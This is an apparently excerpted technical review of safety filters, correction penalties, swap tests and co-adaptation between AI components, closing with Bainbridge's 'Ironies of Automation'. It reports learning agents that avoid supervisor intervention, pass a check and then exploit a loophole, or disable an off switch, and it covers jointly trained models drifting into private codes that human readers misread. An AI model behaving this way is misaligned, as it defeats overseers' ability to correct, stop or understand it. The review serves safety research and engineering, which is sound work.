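The average rewards follow from the rules of the test. In all 100 of its training runs, Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the place where the supervisor intervened. Evolution strategies learned a more worrying policy, also in all 100 runs, which passes the supervisor's check and then exploits the loophole in reality. An agent that completed the task in both places would have averaged only 1.8.

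Langlois and Everitt call the first kind of evasion an adversarial state incentive, because the learner gains by moving to situations with weaker correction. They call the second an adversarial policy incentive, because the learner gains by changing its policy to avoid triggering corrections. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive. They earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably the best agents here, because their repeated attempts to exploit the loophole show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

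### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring corrections isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms on two grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but its later moves are then often random, which makes the goal harder to reach. A good agent would neither disable the switch nor drink the whisky.

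| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both worlds correctly. In each world, something replaces the agent's chosen moves with others, and an algorithm either takes such replacements into account or doesn't. It cannot tell that the supervisor's interventions are legitimate and the effects of whisky are harmful.

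These are the policies after 100 million training steps on simplified grids, in which the drunken moves tend to lead away from the goal. Virtual Sarsa's behaviour in Off-Switch was unstable late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the deciding factor was whether an algorithm learns about its own current policy, as Sarsa does, or the best possible one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy but still ignores corrections.

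A designer can get both the whisky and the off switch right by changing which move the training program records. For whisky, the program should record the move the agent chose rather than the drunken move it made. Drunkenness then becomes part of how the world responds to the agent's choices, so Q-learning would teach the agent that its choices work out badly after whisky, and the agent would avoid drinking it. For the off switch, the program should keep recording the executed move.

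The result for Q-learning holds only if the system executes every action in every situation again and again. This is possible in Off-Switch, because the supervisor intervenes only some of the time. But a reliable safety filter never lets an unsafe action through, so if the program records only executed actions, its estimate for the unsafe action stays at the starting value. The proposer would keep proposing the action if that value were high and avoid it if it were low, without having learned anything about the danger in either case. The proofs also cover only algorithms that store a separate estimate for each situation and action, whereas modern proposers use neural networks.

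If the corrector is a learned model, a proposer can also learn to make proposals that fool it. This happened in an earlier experiment that Langlois and Everitt cite.

### Action aliasing

The alternative is to record the proposal, which gives the learner some experience of what happens when it proposes something unsafe. But many filters replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, which hides how unsafe the proposal was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

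Suppose a robot's safe speed limit is 1. Whether the policy proposes 1.2 or 5, the filter reduces the speed to 1. The robot moves the same way and earns the same return in both cases, so training can't distinguish a small error from a large one.

This can hurt performance even if the filter always stays on. Let the return from executing speed a be

10 − 10(a − 0.6)²,

so that the best speed is 0.6, well within the limit. Proposals of 1.2 and 5 both earn 8.4. Many algorithms improve a policy by working out which small change would raise the return, but changing 5 to 4.9 makes no difference. The policy could go on proposing 5 indefinitely, although a proposal of 0.6 would earn 10. When an action has several dimensions, the learner loses only the information about how far the proposal goes past the limit. A drone whose filter caps its forward speed can still learn whether to steer left or right.

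Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. One treats the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm records the proposal p, and a critic, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, has to learn the filter's effects from experience. In the example, an accurate critic would give every proposal above 1 the same value, so its estimates would not indicate which way to change such a proposal to improve it.

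The other approach treats the filter as the last step of the policy, so the critic evaluates only safe actions. At a speed of 1, the slope of the critic's estimated return is −8, which correctly indicates that slowing down would help. To adjust the proposal, the algorithm multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. When the proposal is above the limit, that rate is 0, so the product is also 0 and the proposer gets no signal to slow down.

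In theory, the best achievable return is the same either way. Even the training updates are identical for some algorithms, such as A2C, whose policy chooses actions partly at random and whose critic estimates the value of situations instead of actions. The two approaches differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always proposes the same action in a given situation. For these algorithms, treating the filter as part of the environment has an accidental advantage. A neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat function, so its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow where the other approach gives a slope of exactly zero.

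Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, managing a building's energy use, and steering around obstacles to a goal. As predicted, A2C performed the same whether the filter was treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. With TD3, treating it as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where treating it as part of the policy was slightly better. Several of the runs that treated the filter as part of the policy never converged to a good solution.

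### Penalising the correction

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues use

w ‖p − a‖²,

the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action, multiplied by a weight w. With w = 1, the robot's returns become:

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Return before penalty | Penalty | Return after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
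| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 8.4 | 0.04 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.4 | 16 | −7.6 |

A proposal of 5 now earns a much lower return than one of 1.2. Any reduction towards the limit raises the return, and below the limit the ordinary reward moves the policy the rest of the way to 0.6.

When training treats the filter as part of the policy, a penalty in the reward isn't enough, because the zero gradient through the filter still blocks the signal to the proposer. One fix adds the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly to the training loss. This moves unsafe proposals only as far as the safety limit and doesn't account for corrections later in the run. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts total present and future penalties and acts directly on the unfiltered proposal.

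Both fixes improved TD3's results on all four tasks. The better of the two always did at least as well as treating the filter as part of the environment with a penalty, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so they reflect well-chosen penalties. On the pendulum, large weights sharply reduced returns when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

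With A2C, penalties helped considerably on the pendulum and drone tasks and slightly on the energy task, but hurt slightly on the navigation task, where the shortest safe route runs right along the edge of the obstacles. A policy with some randomness will often propose actions just past that edge, and a penalty encourages it to keep a wider margin than safety requires.

The penalty measures disagreement with the filter, not danger. With w = 1, a proposed speed of 1.1 gets a penalty of 0.01 and a speed of 5 gets a penalty of 16, even if the first would have hit a person and the second would only have scraped a wall. A needless override brings the same penalty as one of the same size that prevents harm. The proposer will learn to avoid useful actions that the filter wrongly forbids, and it gets no penalty for dangerous actions that the filter wrongly allows. It can therefore pick up the filter's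 mistakes, and the two parts may then fail in the same situations.

### The perfect-filter theorem

Filtering a learner's actions need not limit how well it eventually performs, though engineers often assume it must. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a proposer trains with a perfect filter and keeps the same filter afterwards, it can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules.

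The definition of "perfect" relies on a safe set, the largest set of situations from which the system can avoid failure for ever. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside this set. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

1. Every action it outputs is safe.
2. It leaves every safe proposal unchanged.

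The theorem also assumes that:

- such a filter exists and doesn't change over time;
- every training run starts inside the safe set;
- the environment's behaviour and the reward don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- the safe set isn't empty, and it and the functions involved meet some technical conditions.

Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learner proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy comes within a small amount ε of the best return possible with the filter, the executed actions come within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

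The best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. The filter never changes a safe action, so the learner can still follow the best safe policy. Everything the system executes is safe, so no filtered policy can do better.

Action aliasing is consistent with the theorem, which describes what an algorithm achieves if it converges to the best policy. Aliasing can prevent a practical algorithm from reaching that policy.

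The theorem guarantees only the quality of the executed actions, so it allows the proposals to be terrible. Suppose the robot's return now rises with its speed, so that the best safe speed is exactly 1. With the filter in place, policies that propose 1, 1.2 and 5 are all optimal. The differences appear only if something happens to the filter:

| Filter | Executed speed if the policy proposes 1 | If it proposes 1.2 | If it proposes 5 |
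|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Limit wrongly set to 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Stops the robot instead of slowing it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem covers only the first row. Removing the filter makes two of the policies unsafe, one of them extremely so. A mistaken limit does the same to a lesser degree. Changing the replacement action keeps the robot safe but stops it from doing its job. The training returns would not have distinguished the three policies beforehand.

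Oh and colleagues say that the same filter has to stay in place, and they keep it in place in their experiments. They trained a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled area. One filter approved an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred under either of two standard methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. Neither filter meets the definition of perfect, since the first can reject safe actions and the second can accept unsafe ones. The results suggest that an imperfect but reasonably good filter needn't reduce performance much,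 though the theorem doesn't prove this.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a neural-network filter and point out that the theorem gives no guarantee for a learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

### How much proposers adapt to their filters

A proposer that has trained with a filter usually works better with it than one that hasn't. In *FAITH*, a simulated car that trained through its filter earned an average return of 19.2 on a circling task. When the policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections, the return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. The filter was also learning and saw different proposals in the two cases, which may explain part of the gap. However, a new policy that trained through the finished, frozen filter earned 18.5 with no violations, so a proposer can adapt to a fixed filter.

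Part of the benefit comes from avoiding what engineers call chattering, in which the policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a small quadrotor drone flying a figure of eight. In tests on the real drone with the filter on, a policy trained without any safety measures scored 264 out of a possible 375, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections scored 316 and had smoother control. A policy trained without the filter, but penalized for breaking the limits, scored 312. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to have come from learning where the limits were, which the policy could do without the filter.

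The filter mattered more in a competitive game. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to reach an opponent's touchdown line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They trained their robots with a safety filter and no penalty for corrections, then compared them with robots trained by four other methods, each tested with and without the same filter added after training.

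Adding the filter after training made the other robots safer, raising the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points. But their win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points and stayed between 40% and 54%, compared with 76.5% for the robots trained with the filter. In a version of the game with separate attackers and defenders, adding the filter cut the win rate of the strongest rival method from 68% to 46%.

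Wu and colleagues conclude that their policies learned to cooperate with the filter by avoiding unnecessary overrides, while the other policies kept making unsafe proposals that the filter had to block. This is plausible, and the win rates do show that their policies adapted to the filter. But they don't report how often the filter intervened, so we can't tell whether their policies triggered it less.

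A policy trained without a penalty for overrides could learn to avoid those that hurt its performance while continuing to rely on those that help. If a correction throws a robot off balance and loses it the game, the ordinary reward will favour proposals that don't trigger the correction. If the correction produces the best available movement anyway, as when the filter reduces a speed of 5 to the ideal speed of 1, the policy would get no more reward by proposing 1 itself.

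### Switching the filter off

The most direct way to measure this reliance is a swap test that removes the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this in simulation. They trained policies with the filter, using four different weights for the correction penalty, then measured how closely each policy followed the figure of eight with the filter on and off. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
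|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 were within 4 points of each other with the filter on. When it was turned off, the policies with weights of 0.1 and 1 could hardly fly the course, while the one with a weight of 10 did as well as before. The filtered flights alone gave no reason to expect this difference. A count of overrides might have given a warning, although a low count can have several causes.

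The policy that scored highest with the filter on was also one of the two that depended on it most. A designer who chose the penalty weight by filtered score alone would have picked 1, and that policy loses about 85% of its score when the filter fails. Choosing 10 instead would have lowered the filtered score by less than 4 points. The unfiltered scores for both weights varied widely between flights, so their averages are imprecise, but the gap between them is far too large to ignore.

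Every policy broke the limits when the filter was off, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. A policy could score well despite this because the score measures only how closely the drone followed the course, and the course itself went slightly outside the permitted area. With the penalty of 10, the drone could therefore do its task without the filter, but it still broke the limits that the filter had enforced.

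This also affects how an investigator should assign responsibility for a failure. Suppose an operator switches off the filter to save computing power, and a drone trained with a weight of 0.1 flies into a wall. The policy's proposals caused the crash, but the same proposals may have scored well throughout training. Fixing the policy would mean changing its training. The operator's decision was also a cause, and how much blame the operator deserves depends partly on whether anyone had tested the drone without its filter and told the operator the result.

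*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an even clearer case of dependence. In a simulation with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98.3% of runs without the filter. The paper attributes this to action aliasing. A policy trained with an algorithm that stays closer to the actions in its training data collided in 8.0%. The choice of algorithm therefore greatly affected how much the proposer depended on its filter.

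### Training a proposer to work without its filter

One way to reduce this dependence is distillation, which trains the proposer to imitate the filtered actions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, distillation eliminated collisions in the setting with three robots, even with the filter off. With 16 robots, a number the policies hadn't trained with, they collided in 2% to 13% of runs. Without distillation, both algorithms tested collided in every run.

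The training data contained no crowded situations in which the robots were close to colliding. Learning from a good filter generally has this problem, because the filter keeps the system out of the situations where the proposer would most need training. Distillation can teach the proposer what the filter does in the situations the system encounters, but the proposer has to generalise to the rest.

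Imitation alone also limits performance, because the policy can't become better than the controller it copies. The full method therefore adds training on an ordinary reward. Giving this reward more weight relative to distillation raised the rate at which robots reached their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, with no collisions in the training setting. But the robots collided more often in the larger crowd as the reward's weight increased.

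In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026), a policy learns by imitating demonstrations, some of which may be unsafe. After each imitation step, the algorithm takes several steps that move the policy's actions towards the closest safe ones. Because the two kinds of step are separate, the designer doesn't have to combine imitation and safety into a single score. Cao and Borrelli tested the method on autonomous racing, where the finished policy drives without a filter.

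Compared with ordinary imitation, this method reduced the share of runs that broke the safety limits from 15% to 1%, with equally fast laps. Adding a safety penalty to the imitation score, even with the best weight, led to about six times as many violations as this method did. Cao and Borrelli prove that their method approaches safe behaviour under certain conditions, but acknowledge that the racing task doesn't meet them. They attribute the improvement to the data the policy collected as it trained. They note that a policy trained behind a filter doesn't inherit the filter's guarantee. Their policy still broke the limits in 1% of runs, so a designer who can't accept that rate would have to keep a filter.

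## When both parts adapt to each other

Co-adaptation happens when each part changes in response to the other, through training or experience. When a drone policy adapts to a fixed safety filter, the adaptation is one-sided, because the filter behaves the same way whatever the policy learns. Co-adaptation also differs from two parts each getting better at their own job. If a planner learns to write clearer plans, that should help any competent executor, but if it learns to leave out the steps its own executor always adds, that will help only that executor.

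All of these changes can raise a system's success rate, so an engineer can't tell from the rate alone which of them occurred. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about failures, since an agent may depart from a sound plan or faithfully carry out a bad one, and the final result looks the same. To tell the cases apart, an engineer has to separate the parts and try them with other partners.

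### Swap tests and interaction effects

An engineer who has kept the old and new versions of both parts can extend a swap test to all four combinations. Write S(new, old) for the score of the new proposer with the old corrector, and so on. The interaction effect is

I = S(new, new) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(old, old).

The interaction effect is the total change minus the changes that each new part makes when paired with the old version of the other. It is zero if those two changes add up to the total change.

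A positive interaction effect doesn't prove co-adaptation. For example, the earlier planner and executor do well 50% and 40% of the time, respectively, and so succeed together in 20% of runs. Two separate teams then raise each figure to 80% without ever running the new parts together.

| | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 20% | 40% |
| New planner | 32% | 64% |

The new planner alone adds 12 points to the success rate and the new executor alone adds 20, but together they add 44, so the interaction effect is 12 points. This effect arises only because good plans help more when the executor can carry them out. The new planner's proportional effect is the same with either executor, multiplying the success rate by 1.6.

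If a new planner makes the system worse with the old executor but better with the new one, the planner's overall quality alone can't explain the reversal.

### A planner and controller that learn from joint successes

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulated robot arm. A planner generates a series of images showing how the scene should look at successive points in a task, and a controller moves the arm to match each image.

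In ORCHID, both parts first learn from human demonstrations. The pair then attempts many tasks, with several tries at each, and the program saves the first success. The planner trains on the scenes the controller actually reached in these runs, and the controller trains on the actions that reached them. The cycle repeats.

After one round, Grislain and colleagues ran a swap test on CALVIN, a benchmark of 34 manipulation tasks. They trained the old and new versions on equal amounts of data, so the new ones wouldn't benefit just from having seen more. The score is the average number of tasks the robot completes in a row, out of five.

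| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| New planner | 2.45 | 2.89 |

The new planner lowers the score by 0.24 beside the old controller and raises it by 0.03 beside the new one. The interaction effect is

2.89 − 2.45 − 2.86 + 2.69 = 0.27,

which is more than the total gain of 0.20. The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02, so the interaction is far too large to be noise. The planner's gain of 0.03 is less certain.

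The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders of introducing the new parts, gives these shares of the gain:

planner: (−0.24 + 0.03) / 2 = −0.105

controller: (0.17 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.305.

A manager who saw the planner's negative share might go back to the old planner, which would lower the score slightly, from 2.89 to 2.86. The share is negative only because half of it comes from pairing the new planner with a controller that nobody plans to use again.

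The new planner did worse with the old controller, even though it had learned from scenes that this same controller had reached. Its images were easier to reach, as the average distance between the planned and actual images fell by about 7%. But the same image may be compatible with several ways of gripping an object, only some of which lead to success. Grislain and colleagues suggest that the old controller had learned which movements go with the images in human demonstrations, and that the new planner's images followed a different pattern.

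Both controllers were also tested on single tasks with correct images from expert demonstrations. The old controller succeeded 90.0% of the time and the new one 87.6%. The new controller is therefore not better in general, and its gain depends on which planner supplies its plans.

Grislain and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the gain is specific to the new planner, because the new controller also gained 0.17 with the old planner. This is probably because the old pair produced the successful runs that both new parts learned from, so the new controller had trained on runs that the old planner guided. Neither new part had trained alongside the new version of the other. They seem to work well together because they learned from the same runs, much as the old pair had learned from the same human demonstrations.

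Later rounds may have fitted the controller more closely to its own planner. After three rounds, the controller succeeded in 92.1% of single tasks with its own planner's images and 91.2% with expert images. The difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But a general-purpose controller should have done better with the expert images.

### When taking turns goes wrong

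Co-adaptation can also make a system much worse. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model and its harness, the program that steers the model's execution. A harness can both propose and correct, since it can suggest the next step and check what the model does. One model, the Engineer, writes the harness, and another, the Solver, uses it to do household chores in ALFWorld.

Wu and colleagues first trained the Solver and the harness in long, alternating phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after one stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find out why, they tested the Solvers from the second and third stages both without a learned harness and with the second-stage harness.

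| | No harness | Second-stage harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage Solver | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Third-stage Solver | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

With the harness fixed, success fell by 47.5 points. The Solver lost 34.5 points even without a harness, so Wu and colleagues count these as lost ability. The other 13.0 points are the interaction effect, which they call a loss of compatibility. This effect also appears in relative terms, since the earlier Solver kept 95% of its success rate when the harness was added, while the later one kept only 65%.

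However, this split describes the third-stage Solver with an outdated harness. In the actual run, the Solver had a new harness and scored 48.5%, about the same as with no harness. The actual fall between the two stages was therefore 30 points. The Solver accounted for a loss of 34.5 points, offset by a gain of 4.5 because the new harness no longer did any harm. The Engineer's update seems to have fixed the incompatibility without restoring the Solver's lost ability.

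A swap test measures only what each part contributes now, so it can't show whether the trouble started with the Solver. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Solver learned worse behaviour by practising with an unsuitable harness, although they don't test this directly.

One failed task shows how the harness interfered. The Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness's record of executed actions had a "final_action" entry nested inside an "action" entry, but the code looked for a single entry called "action.final_action", which didn't exist. As a result, the harness never registered that the sponge was clean. It kept instructing the Solver to find and clean the sponge, and the run looped until it reached the 50-turn limit.

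The third-stage Solver finished the same task in 14 turns without the harness, and the second-stage Solver finished it in 14 turns with the faulty harness. Removing the harness or using the second-stage Solver would therefore have prevented the failure, so both the bug and the change in the Solver pass the but-for test, like the two errors in the missed check. The bug is the obvious thing to fix, but a developer who had tested this task only with the second-stage Solver could easily have missed it. Fixing the bug also wouldn't prevent every failure. In another task, the third-stage Solver, running without any harness, cleaned a potato and went to the right place but never put the potato down.

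Wu and colleagues' solution, JoMoHa, trains both parts on the outcome of the same run and adds several forms of coordination:

- When the algorithm estimates the reward that a part should expect, it takes into account the conditions the part is working under, including the stage of training.
- It scales the two parts' returns separately, because one writes a program once and the other acts over many turns.
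- A recorded run counts for more or less depending on how likely the partner's current version would be to behave the same way.
- The Solver gets three updates for every two of the Engineer's.

With all four, the system reached 97.0%. Joint training without them reached 88.5%, slightly less than the 89.5% from training the Solver alone with no learned harness, so joint training isn't enough by itself. Alternating isn't always harmful, since HiMAC did better with alternating phases than with simultaneous updates. Long phases are risky because each part adapts to a version of the other that then changes.

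Reusing old data causes a similar problem. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three language models one member at a time. Collecting new conversations after each update, instead of reusing those recorded before the first, raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 71.1% to 88.1% and required about 11% more generated text.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the smallest model in a trained team with a larger and newer one. The team's score on the same problems immediately fell by 18%. When they first briefly trained the new model on 500 examples of the team's work, the drop largely disappeared, and the team went on to do much better than before. The new model also had to learn the team's message format, so lost co-adaptation may explain only some of the fall. Still, a report of a swap test should say whether the new part had time to adjust, because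 the test estimates the benefit of a planned upgrade if it did and the loss from an emergency replacement if it didn't.

### Whether messages keep their meaning

If a planner and its executor communicate in English but train only on whether the task succeeds, their words can lose their usual meanings, because nothing in the reward requires them to keep those meanings. Researchers call this language drift. It makes the system harder to investigate, because someone who reads the plan may misunderstand the instructions.

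Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse it in a very simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the literally correct message, and e the probability that the executor follows a message literally. The chance of success is

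i × e + (1 − i)(1 − e),

because two reversals cancel out. The pair is perfect if i and e are both 1. It is just as perfect if both are 0, when "red" means blue.

Training changes i at a rate proportional to e − ½, and e at a rate proportional to i − ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that if i + e starts below 1, the pair ends up with the reversed code. For example, suppose the executor starts at e = 0.7 and the instructor at i = 0.2. The executor mostly understands English, but the instructor is further below ½ than the executor is above it, so training eventually reverses the executor.

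The proposed remedy is to add a second instructor, whose task swaps the correct buttons. If the two instructors start out the same, their effects on the executor cancel at first, so the instructors learn the executor's existing meanings before they can change them. An executor that starts above ½ then keeps the English meanings. The proof covers only this game.

Jacob and colleagues also tested a strategy game called MiniRTS, in which an instructor chooses from 500 orders written by people and an executor controls an army. Both parts first imitated human players, then trained together on wins and losses. Afterward, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the instructor ordered swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the mistake gave it an advantage. Executors that trained with three instructors, each playing under different rules, built the wrong unit about a third less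 often.

In a swap test, the jointly trained executor won 65.7% of games with its own instructor and 48.4% with one that had only imitated people. Drift doesn't explain the whole drop, because the imitating instructor is also a weaker strategist. It won 30.3% of games when paired with an executor that had also only imitated people. The test didn't pair the jointly trained instructor with the imitating executor, so it can't measure an interaction effect.

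Drift makes overrides harder to identify. Suppose a log shows that the instructor ordered a swordsman and the executor built a spearman. The executor may have replaced a poor order with a better one. Or the pair may have come to use "swordsman" for spearmen, and the executor followed the order. An investigator who compares the proposal p with the executed action a would count an override in both cases. Testing the instructor with an executor that uses the ordinary meanings would help to distinguish the two cases.

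Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. When the pair invented its own code, the trained listener was right 98% of the time and people were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Those messages were clearly not English, but messages can also drift while remaining good English.

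In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers varied how much of the two networks trained together:

| What trained | Trained listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image recognition | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image recognition | 96% | 88% |

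As the speaker and listener trained together, the listener got better at interpreting the speaker's captions, but the captions became harder for people to understand. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the caption had acquired an extra meaning that only the pair shared, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture darker. They call this pragmatic drift. Checking whether a caption is grammatical and true wouldn't detect it. When they instead trained speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, people understood three of the four kinds of speaker better than before, though one of the three improved by only a point.

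Current language models don't seem to develop such codes just by working together. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that ordinary models failed to form a shared shorthand over six repetitions of a similar game, and formed one only after special training. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of two models played Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on hints, and scored roughly between what each model scored with copies of itself. Older agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Models that haven't trained together presumably have to rely on meanings that both already know.

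Training on results can weaken those meanings. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding a model only for its final answer sets no limit on how far its written reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of texts does. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems and had other models guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. Separately trained copies of these two models also had more trouble following one another's reasoning, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. The third model showed no such effect, probably because its training mostly taught it to stop writing once it had answered.

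These were models reasoning alone. A planner must also write something its executor can use, but an executor that trains alongside the planner can learn to use almost anything.

None of these recent experiments tests whether a jointly trained planner and executor still use words in the ordinary way, but a method for doing so exists. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied models that send each other internal numerical representations instead of text. In one set-up, compared with sending no message, sending the correct message lowered accuracy on 100 mathematics problems by 1.00 point, and sending a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points. The content of the correct message therefore added 5.17 points, which nearly offset the harm of receiving a message and made the messages seem to have almost no effect.

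An engineer could test written plans in the same way, and could also have a person paraphrase each plan. If the executor did worse with the paraphrased plans, it might depend on a private code, or it might handle unfamiliar wording badly. Giving both versions to an executor that had never trained with this planner would help separate these explanations, because a private code should help only an executor that trained with the planner.

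### The case for letting parts adapt

Many engineers would object that co-adaptation is the goal, not a defect. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, calls the joint adaptation of agents and their tools the central challenge for the next stage of research, and credit assignment the first technical barrier. Co-adaptation can also improve performance substantially. After three rounds of ORCHID, Grislain and colleagues' robot completed an average of 4.28 tasks in a row, up from 2.69. After a fourth, longer round it completed 4.52, compared with 4.35 for a much larger model trained on far more data.

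Co-adaptation may account for only some of this improvement. In the swap test, where the amount of data was equal, replacing both parts added 0.20 tasks. The other gains came from further rounds with a growing collection of successful runs, and the experiments don't separate the effects of more data and a better fit. But an engineer who kept the parts from adapting would probably lose some performance.

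When both parts adapt to each other, a part no longer has a score independent of its partner. Grislain and colleagues' old controller does better than their new one when tested with expert images, but the new one works better with either planner. Explaining an upgrade of both parts therefore takes four evaluations instead of two, one for each combination of old and new parts, and a project with ten saved versions of each part has 100 possible pairs. Even after testing every pair, engineers can divide the interaction effect between the parts only by convention.

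Designers can limit this dependence by varying or freezing the partners during training. In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), agents learn a cooperative cooking game in levels. At each level, they train with a group of frozen partners from the level below, starting with hand-designed partners. Biswas and colleagues prove that private signals cannot arise under this scheme if the hand-designed partners have none and a single policy can work well with every partner in the group.

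A system can also perform well without its parts depending closely on each other. Wu and colleagues ran another swap test on their coordinated system, trying all four pairings of harnesses and Solvers saved a third of the way through training and at the end. The final pair succeeded 96.5% of the time, and the other three pairs 95.0%. The interaction effect was 1.5 points, which is probably three tasks out of 200, compared with a loss of 13.0 points in the run that collapsed. A team choosing between two equally capable systems could use such a test to pick the one whose parts are easier to replace and to judge separately, as long as it has kept old versions of both systems' parts.

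## How people check a machine's proposals

A person who corrects a machine's proposals adapts to the machine too, even without being retrained. After a thousand good proposals, most people check the next one less closely than they checked the first. They may also have learned which mistakes the machine tends to make. Experience can therefore make a human corrector better or worse, even if the proposer doesn't change.

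### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, such as noticing that the automation has failed and taking over.

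Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

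Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. A computer can consider more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only check whether the decisions look acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

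Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without use, and it takes time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly can't prepare this way, and needs more skill than usual because something has usually gone wrong already. The automation may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault was out of control.

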